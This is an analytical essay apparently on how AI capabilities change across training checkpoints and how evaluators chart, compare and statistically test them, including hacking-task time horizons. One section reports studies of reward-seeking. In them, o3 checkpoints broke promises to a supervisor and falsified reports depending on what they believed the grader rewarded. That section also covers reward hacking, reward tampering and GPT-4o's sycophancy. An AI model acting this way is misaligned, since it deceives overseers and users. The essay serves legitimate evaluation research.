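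Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times between the early versions and the final one, rather than just running the same recipe for longer. In this respect, the model probably resembles R1 more than Olmo. Extrapolating a smooth curve from the early checkpoints might have predicted the final one poorly.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

A higher score may mean that a model has learned something new, or that it more often does something it could already do. Cheng and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by comparing answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and used an AI model to identify the strategy in each answer.

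The trained version used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. On one programming question, the original model's 16 answers used three approaches, one of which was to find neighbouring values with binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. After training, all 16 answers used that approach.

About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The training may have made rare strategies common without creating them, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

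This matters when a user can try many times. Cheng and colleagues measured how often the models solved a problem on one attempt, and how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On many mathematics tests, training raised the one-attempt rate but lowered the 1,024-attempt rate. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but no longer used some unusual approaches that had occasionally worked on harder ones. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised the one-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%.

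A patient attacker might therefore benefit less from a new checkpoint than its single-attempt success rate suggests. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts without getting caught gains little when the success rate rises from 5% to 10%, but gains a lot if training makes a previously hopeless attack work even occasionally. We can't tell from mathematics problems which of these changes is more common in hacking.

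Training on one subject also had unpredictable effects on others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. The researchers explain this with a simplified account in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick strategies that worked on the training problems. If another task needs a strategy the model now picks less often, its score on that task falls, even though it can carry out each strategy as well as before.

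In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied why reinforcement learning had improved question-answering search agents by up to 32 points. Selvendran divided the agents' work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Either the trained or the original version could fill each role, and Selvendran tested all 16 combinations to estimate how much each role contributed to the gains.

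Better search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, more of it came from extracting the answer. A large score increase can thus come partly from stating the right answer after finding it. This still helps users, who need the answer, but a 32-point gain doesn't mean the agent became 32 points better at research.

### How a small gain can look like a jump

Long tasks make small improvements look larger when the tester counts only complete successes. If the 32 steps of AISI's network attack are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the completion rate is *p*³², so raising *p* from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles that rate from 30% to 60%.

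The same improvement has a much smaller effect on a short task:

| Success rate per step | Completes 7 steps | Completes 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 48% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 70% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 77% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 89% | 60% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 96.3% to 98.4%, its failure rate falls by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. Whether this counts as a small change depends partly on which rate one looks at. The failure rate is usually more informative for an agent that works through long tasks on its own.

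Steady progress can also look like a sudden new ability. Suppose three checkpoints succeed at 80%, 90% and 95% of individual steps, each failing half as often as the one before. If a tester gives each checkpoint ten attempts at the 32-step attack, the first will almost certainly fail every time, and the second has a 71% chance of failing every time. The third has an 88% chance of completing the attack at least once. The tester would probably report that only the third checkpoint could do it, although the model had improved at a constant rate.

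### Why real attempts are not independent

In a real attack, the steps are not equally hard, and that can reverse the conclusion. If a model always succeeds at 31 of the 32 steps and succeeds at the remaining one 30% of the time, its completion rate is also 30%. To reach 60%, it has to succeed at that step twice as often. The completion rate would double as in the earlier example, but the doubling would reflect a large improvement in a particular skill.

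Agents can also try again after a failure. If each try at a step succeeds 80% of the time, a model that tries at most twice will get past the step 96% of the time, and one that tries up to three times will do so 99.2% of the time. Over 32 steps, the third try raises the completion rate from 27% to 77%, even though the second model is no better at any single try. Retrying helps only if some failures are due to chance, because a model that lacks the necessary technique will usually fail on the third try too.

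Retries use up tokens, so a slow start can also leave a model with too few for the end of the attack. A checkpoint that finishes the early steps in fewer tokens would then do better on the later steps, even if its skill at them had not changed.

Early choices also affect later steps. An agent that finds an administrator's password may be able to skip several obstacles, while one that takes another route may have to overcome them all. Suppose a good route leads to a complete attack 80% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. A model that picks the good route a third of the time will complete 30% of its attempts. It can reach 60% by picking the good route about 73% of the time, without getting better at carrying out either route. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of shift in strategy in mathematics and programming, so it could plausibly happen in hacking too.

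The simple formula doesn't seem to fit AISI's step counts very well. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, a model that succeeded in 30% of its attempts would complete an average of about 12 steps in the ones that failed. The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed roughly 18. Perhaps the hardest steps come late in the attack, or the model recovered from some early mistakes. With only seven failed attempts, the difference could also be chance.

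The formula is still a useful warning against reading too much into a doubled completion rate. Several very different changes in the model would double the rate, so the doubling alone cannot show how much the underlying skills improved.

### Changes in behaviour

Further training can also change what a model tends to do with its abilities. The worst incidents with Mythos Preview inside Anthropic came from earlier checkpoints, and the company reported much better behaviour after changing the training. The larger Olmo also improved by 14.8 points on Ai2's safety tests as it got better at mathematics.

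*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Over the run, o3 showed a troubling increase in reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model thinks the grader will reward instead of what its users and developers want.

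Reward-seeking is different from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but decides against it only because a grader would probably notice. An ordinary test cannot distinguish this model from an honest one, because both behave as intended.

Højmark and colleagues got around this by giving two copies of a checkpoint opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by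 using it.

A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's belief about the grader therefore changed the rate of promise-breaking by 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 points earlier. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

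The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it thought the grader wanted honesty, but its honesty also depended more on who it thought was grading it. A tester using a scenario that obviously checked for honesty might therefore have wrongly concluded that further training had made the model more trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints with different beliefs about what the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law preferred. On average across 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

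The evidence has limits. The increase was smaller on two of the four main programming tests, and uncertain for some pairs of authorities. The false beliefs came from extra training, which could affect checkpoints in ways that are hard to detect, although the researchers checked and rejected several alternative explanations. The released o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked, so it may not break its promises as often.

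There are signs of something similar at Anthropic. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training tasks that were easy to exploit from those that were hard to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. The model's unwritten reasoning about graders also grew. A tester who read only the model's written reasoning could have missed this change.

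In December 2026, vigji repeated the experiment with published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the same effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo is a much smaller model than o3, and Ai2 trained it on different tasks, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they show that a developer cannot assume its own model has changed in the same way as o3.

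Researchers have only begun to explain why some traits spread during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study one possible pressure, the variety of training tasks, and hypothesizes that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

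If a model is trained equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them can earn rewards in 1% of the training. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn rewards in all of it, so the algorithm has many more chances to strengthen that habit. In the simplified model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four kinds of game with built-in loopholes, including one where they could tamper with their own reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Adding flawed tasks late in training may therefore introduce bad behavior that earlier checkpoints did not have, even if the tasks also make the model much better at its work.

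## How model names and release dates distort records of progress

Public records of AI progress show very little of the change that happens during training. A typical chart plots each model's test result against its release date as a single named point, even if the training run lasted months and produced hundreds of checkpoints. The chart's maker then fits a curve through the models that beat all earlier ones.

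### How AISI and METR chart time horizons

AISI uses this method to track hacking ability. It estimates each model's 80% time horizon from its narrow suite of tasks, then fits an exponential curve to the best models so far. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

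Leaving out any single model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of all its tasks, relying on expert estimates for the rest. AISI also didn't specify which Mythos checkpoint produced the new time horizon, although it credited the results on its cyber ranges to the newer one.

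On 8 May, METR added "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The word "early" is a useful warning about which version METR tested, but it is lost when someone copies the number into another chart under the model's ordinary name.

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2 has no published estimate. Some public models don't have one either. When METR added the Mythos entry, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

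### When a score and its date belong to different checkpoints

Plotting an early checkpoint at the release date understates the model that people actually received. Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, and a tester measures a checkpoint six weeks (1.38 months) older than the release. If the model improved at the same rate as the trend, the released version's horizon is longer by a factor of

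2^(1.38 / 4.7) ≈ 1.23.

A model with a true horizon of 10 hours would therefore appear on the chart at about 8.2 hours.

The error can be much bigger, because one model may improve faster than the trend during post-training. Epoch AI's results suggest, very roughly, that the April version of Mythos Preview was four months of ordinary progress ahead of the early version, which is a factor of 1.8 at this doubling time.

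Old checkpoints can also distort the doubling time. Take two models released a year apart, with a true doubling time of 4.7 months, and suppose the tester sometimes measures a checkpoint six weeks older than the release:

| Model tested too early | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|
| Neither, or both | 4.7 months |
| Only the earlier model | 4.2 months |
| Only the later model | 5.3 months |

Testing some models early and others at release distorts the trend. Testing every model six weeks early would lower all the horizons by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. A real trend uses more than two models, so one old checkpoint usually distorts it less than in this example.

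Errors in the human completion times have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A record can therefore give a fairly reliable pace of progress even if its figure for a particular model is badly wrong.

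Comparing a new model with an early checkpoint of its predecessor can also overstate the progress between them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Some of that improvement may already have been in the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April.

### Why progress seems to happen on launch day

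Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, but a chart of releases shows the whole improvement at once, on 7 April. The chart accurately shows when partners got access to the new capabilities, but it is a poor record of when the model developed them.

The launch date also affects how fast progress seems to be. The "two" in the title of a Substack essay about Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, matches the two months between the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and the launch of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview only 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out, so work on the two models must have overlapped considerably. The essay also considers less dramatic explanations for the jump. Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the trend would suggest, and Anthropic may have optimized it more heavily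 for the company's internal benchmarks.

It would be better to plot each score at the date the developer saved the checkpoint and mark the release separately, but developers rarely publish checkpoint dates.

### How capability indexes combine scores

No single test covers the whole history of AI, because Epoch AI finds that benchmarks typically saturate, meaning that the best models get close to the maximum score, within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. A simple version of the formula is

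expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A model doesn't need to take every test, since the tests it shares with other models connect it to the scale. This is convenient, but it requires careful labels. If a researcher enters some scores from an early checkpoint and others from the final one under the same name, the method will estimate a single capability for both, as if they were one model.

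Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic chose as the break between the lines.

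With so few data points, the last model's launch date affects the measured rate of progress nearly as much as its score does. If a model scores six points higher than its predecessor and comes out 61 days later, the index is rising by 36 points a year. If the company holds the same model back for another six weeks, the rate falls to 21 points a year.

According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR later estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 but was unsure why. On LessWrong, dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the data quite well. Both readings include some acceleration, but they differ in how much of the gain came from one unusually good model.

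METR's chart also includes unreleased models under code names. dprkay noticed that "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" had the same dates as public models and guessed that each was another checkpoint from the same pretrained base. The guess was reasonable, but a shared date is weak evidence of a shared base. The gap within each pair was 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

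Two days after dprkay's comment, METR (2026) revealed that "Model 3 Early" was the snapshot it had evaluated for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR made its observations on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. Until then, a reader could easily have counted one set of weights as two models.

### Why saturated tests hide differences between checkpoints

The ECI formula helps explain why a test becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. If further training raises *a*(*C* − *D*) by 0.5, a checkpoint that scored 50% will score 62%, but one that scored 98% will score only 98.8%. On a test with 100 questions, the first checkpoint gains 12 correct answers and the second gains less than one. A tester would almost certainly miss the second improvement, even though the underlying gain is the same.

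Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with a steep curve will probably saturate quickly, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The same steepness makes the benchmark very good at separating two checkpoints while their scores are near the middle of the scale.

Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If it passes nearly everything, METR's fitted curve extends beyond the longest tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the early Mythos checkpoint had already reached that range. The interval for that checkpoint runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, which is nearly a year of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's results. The April version could have been substantially better without METR's suite being able to show it.

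AISI has the same problem with its narrow suite. Mythos Preview passed all of the longest tasks, which take a human expert up to 12 hours, so AISI could not determine how quickly the model's reliability would drop on longer ones.

Some of Anthropic's tests have also stopped being informative. The company used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities, since a model that failed them could not be close to the threshold. Mythos Preview exceeded the level of top human experts on these tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out those capabilities. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated and partly because it used simulated people.

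An index can't fully solve this problem. When Anthropic calculated Mythos Preview's AECI, most of the benchmarks were below the model's level, so the estimate had large error bars. In the ECI formula, a score of 100% would require infinite capability, so a statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Choosing 99.9% instead of 99% puts the model's capability 50% further above the benchmark's difficulty, if no other benchmark lowers the estimate. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). However, the new index is still sensitive to this choice, according to Tim H (2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

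Equal gains on a scale may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

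Harder tests would help, but they are expensive and have to get harder as models improve. With the tasks it had, METR could not set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Changes under an unchanged name

A developer can also replace a model after launch and keep the name. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model with the same name in October. The upgrade raised the score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified from 33.4% to 49.0%. Epoch AI's index uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its reference point of 130, so that score needs a date as well as a name.

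The best-known early dispute was about GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared its March and June versions. In their first draft, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor soon found that the test was seriously flawed because every number in it was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was checking. The share of programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, but largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The change in behaviour could break a customer's software, but it was not good evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability.

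The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 was a clearer failure. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and user trials had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

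The update that made GPT-4o flatter users was one of several major updates to the model in ChatGPT within a year, and most charts represent them all with a single point at May 2024. Users noticed the flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They would have been much less likely to notice an update that made the model better at attacking company networks.

Some products change far more often. In September 2025, the software company Cursor described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It released a checkpoint to users, recorded which suggestions they accepted, and used those records to train the next checkpoint. Each round took one and a half to two hours. A week-long evaluation could span more than 80 rounds, so a single score for "Tab" would be an average over many checkpoints.

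A preview can also score higher than the product released under the same name. In December 2024, OpenAI showed a version of o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. With far more computing, it scored 87.5%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, OpenAI said the released model was a different one, tuned for chat and other products, and used less computing per question. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released version, on public example puzzles from ARC-AGI.

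The preview's score accurately recorded what OpenAI could do in December. Plotting it in April as o3's score would be misleading, because customers never got that model at those settings. The published Mythos score, by contrast, understated the product's capability.

### How outsiders can detect a changed model

The simplest protection is to record a dated version name. Epoch AI's data, for example, lists "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" together with the reasoning setting. OpenAI has offered undated names too, such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which gave customers whichever version was then in ChatGPT. A researcher who records only the undated name can't know later which weights produced the result.

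The date in a model's name isn't necessarily its release date. Claude Opus 4.5 has the identifier "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", but Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025, 23 days after the date in its name. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, choosing one date over the other changes the expected horizon by about 12%.

Developers also withdraw dated versions of their models. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the developer can check whether an old score came from an early checkpoint or the released one.

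When a model's name doesn't reliably identify its version, a tester can look for changes by comparing the model's outputs over time. The tester sends the same prompts many times, waits, and sends them again. Language models generate text partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed. A two-sample test checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

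In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the original public weights. Eleven of the services gave answers with a detectably different distribution. Their best simple test detected a typical change about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt.

A cheaper way to detect changes in a model is to track the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues requested a single token at a time and could detect a change as small as one step of further training. But many companies don't provide these probabilities, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

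These methods can detect a change but usually can't identify its cause. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse. One fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour. Customers would have seen different outputs even though Anthropic had not changed the weights. A new system prompt, a new classifier or a cheaper way of running the model can have a similar effect.

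A test can also miss an important change if it uses the wrong prompts. For example, further training on hacking might barely affect how a model answers trivia questions. Running the test more often helps, but a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly report a change about 18 times a year unless the tester repeats any positive result.

Finally, outsiders can test only the systems they can access. Comparing public outputs would not have revealed that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February.

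## When to test and how to repeat a test

Only a developer and the testers it lets in can test its models before release. They have to decide how often to test, how many attempts to make, and what to keep the same from one test to the next. The calculations below are simplified examples with round numbers, not any company's policy.

### How early a developer has to act

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before its models reach a 16-hour time horizon on hacking tasks. It needs to leave a safety buffer by acting at a lower score, because a model could pass 16 hours between two tests and the developer also needs time to respond.

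The worst case is a model that scores just below the action level. The developer tests again *T* months later, then needs another *L* months to finish the evaluation and strengthen its safeguards. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by (*T* + *L*)/*D* doublings in the meantime. The first score may also have been too low by *e* doublings, and a single checkpoint may jump *J* doublings above the trend. The buffer, measured in doublings, must therefore be at least

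B = (*T* + *L*)/*D* + *e* + *J*.

Suppose the doubling time is AISI's 4.7 months, the developer tests every three months and needs one month to respond, the measurement error is one doubling, and there is no jump. The buffer is then (3 + 1)/4.7 + 1 = 1.85 doublings, a factor of about 3.6. With a 16-hour threshold, the developer has to act when a model scores about 4.4 hours.

Measurement error accounts for more than half of this buffer. Halving the error would raise the action level to 6.3 hours, while halving the interval between tests would raise it only to 5.5 hours. A developer with these numbers would gain more from better tests than from more frequent ones.

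One doubling is also a small allowance for error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is almost 2.5 doublings above the estimate. To allow for an error that large, the developer would have to act when the estimate reached about 1.6 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

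The doubling time is uncertain too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, so the forecast had risen by over two doublings in seven weeks. A developer should recalculate its buffer whenever a new model breaks the trend.

The response time depends on what the developer has to do. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, so a one-month delay leaves two or three weeks for new safeguards. If better security takes longer and extends the total delay to two months, the action level falls to 3.8 hours.

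Doublings are a convenient unit, but Fithian found that those between 2 and 30 minutes are much easier to achieve than later ones. This is not much of a problem for a buffer between 4.4 and 16 hours. But for a one-hour threshold, the same buffer would put the action level at 17 minutes, and a slightly better model might go from there to 30 minutes almost at once.

### How a sudden jump shortens the interval

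The first calculation left out sudden jumps, which were the problem with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's results suggest a gap of roughly four months between the early and April versions of Mythos Preview, which amounts to 0.85 doublings.

A developer that expects jumps can test more often or act at a lower score:

| Possible jump, in doublings | Longest safe interval if the developer acts at 4.4 hours | Action level if it tests every three months |
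|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 4.4 hours |
| 0.25 | 1.8 months | 3.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 20 days | 3.1 hours |
| 0.85 | none | 2.5 hours |

With a jump as large as the one Epoch AI's results suggest, a developer that acted at 4.4 hours could be too late even if it tested every day, because the jump alone would use up the whole allowance for the interval between tests and the response time. The developer would have to act at a lower score or have its safeguards ready in advance.

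A developer can test each checkpoint before anyone uses it. A jump is much less dangerous if the developer finds it while the model is confined to the test environment, although the weights could still be stolen.

Weekly tests would raise the action level from 4.4 to 6.7 hours if they were as accurate as the quarterly ones and no jumps occurred. But a test quick enough to run every week will usually be less accurate. If its error is 1.5 doublings instead of one, the action level is only 4.7 hours. Quick tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a full evaluation.

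### How many attempts a comparison needs

AISI made ten attempts with each Mythos checkpoint on The Last Ones. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten attempts would give a significant result on Fisher's exact test only about 12% of the time, so the comparison was very likely to be inconclusive from the start.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The number of attempts per checkpoint is approximately

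*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For success rates of 30% and 60%, the expression in square brackets is 1.94. Its square is 3.78, and dividing by 0.3² gives 42 attempts. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires nearly 50.

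Smaller differences require far more attempts:

| True success rates | Attempts per checkpoint | Tokens per checkpoint, at 100 million per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 80% | 15 | 1.5 billion |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 4.2 billion |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | 9.3 billion |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | 36 billion |

Despite these large token counts, running the model may not cost much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists a cost limit of about $80 per attempt for The Last Ones, taken from a paper published in March. At that price, 42 attempts would cost about $3,400. Newer models may cost more per token, but a large developer or a government institute should still be able to afford more than ten attempts.

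Attempts with the old checkpoint matter as much as attempts with the new one. If a tester has only ten results from the old checkpoint and can't run it again, they would detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% less than half the time, even with unlimited attempts with the new one. Developers should therefore keep earlier checkpoints available at least until testers have finished comparing them with the released version.

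A developer doesn't need a statistically significant result before taking precautions. If the new checkpoint succeeds six times and the earlier one three times, that is weak evidence that hacking ability has doubled, but a very good reason to make more attempts. While those tests are running, the developer can treat the new checkpoint as more dangerous.

### When partial progress helps

Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of attempts needed. In *The Last Ones*, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues group the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which a tester can use to score how far each attempt got.

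For scores like this, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives 16 × *s*²/*g*² as the approximate number of attempts per checkpoint needed for 80% power. Here, *s* is the standard deviation between attempts, and *g* is the difference in average score that the tester wants to detect.

A standard deviation of seven steps is a reasonable guess for the earlier Mythos checkpoint, since three attempts completed all 32 steps and the other seven averaged about 18. If a new checkpoint got seven steps further on average, 16 attempts with each checkpoint would be enough to detect the difference, using 1.6 billion tokens instead of 4.2 billion. Detecting a ten-step difference would take only eight attempts with each.

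But if the newer checkpoint completes more attacks and gets no further in its failed attempts, the averages might be 22 and 26 steps. Detecting that four-step difference would take 49 attempts, more than would be needed if we only counted completed attacks. Partial scores reduce the number of attempts needed only when the newer checkpoint also gets further in the attempts it fails.

Measures of partial progress help most before a model can complete the task reliably. Suppose one checkpoint completes an attack 1% of the time and the next 5% of the time. A tester who counted only completed attacks would need about 284 attempts with each checkpoint to detect the difference. If the average number of steps completed rose from 12 to 18, with a standard deviation of five, a tester who counted steps would need only 12 attempts with each. Partial progress can therefore provide a warning while complete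 attacks are still rare.

### Repeating a large set of tasks

On a test with hundreds of tasks, good and bad luck partly cancel out, but one run can still be misleading. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting. With nothing changed between runs, a combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

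The attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A small early difference, such as which file the agent opened first, could lead it to a completely different solution. Setting the randomness to zero didn't prevent this, because rounding and the way servers process requests in parallel can still change a token.

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, four complete runs per checkpoint are enough to detect a three-point gain, but detecting a one-point gain takes 36. If a developer runs each checkpoint only once and sees a two-point improvement, the difference may be due to chance.

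*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose the number of repeats. The tester runs 100 tasks ten times each, then compares how much results vary between runs of the same task with how much average results vary between tasks. More repeats add little once the variation between runs, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variation between tasks.

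This works well for estimating a model's general ability, because at that point new tasks are more informative than repeats of old ones. But when two checkpoints attempt the same tasks, much of the variation between tasks cancels out, so more repeats can still make the comparison more precise.

### How a larger token budget can look like a better model

Even a highly significant difference doesn't show that the weights caused it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the testing company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, much more than usual. The models also had a tool that compressed their earlier work so that they could continue after filling their context window.

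About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-point increase, with no change to the weights, would be nearly as large as the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints on The Last Ones.

AISI also found that success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. The increase from 2 million to 50 million tokens in the example is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about five points. A tester who doubled the budget between two checkpoints could easily mistake those five points for the effect of further training.

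A token budget that is too small can also hide a real improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, both Mythos checkpoints would probably have scored 0 of 10. Splitting a large budget into several short attempts wouldn't help, because each would be too short.

Longer tasks need higher token limits. On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a human would take. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine whether a model has passed a 16-hour threshold.

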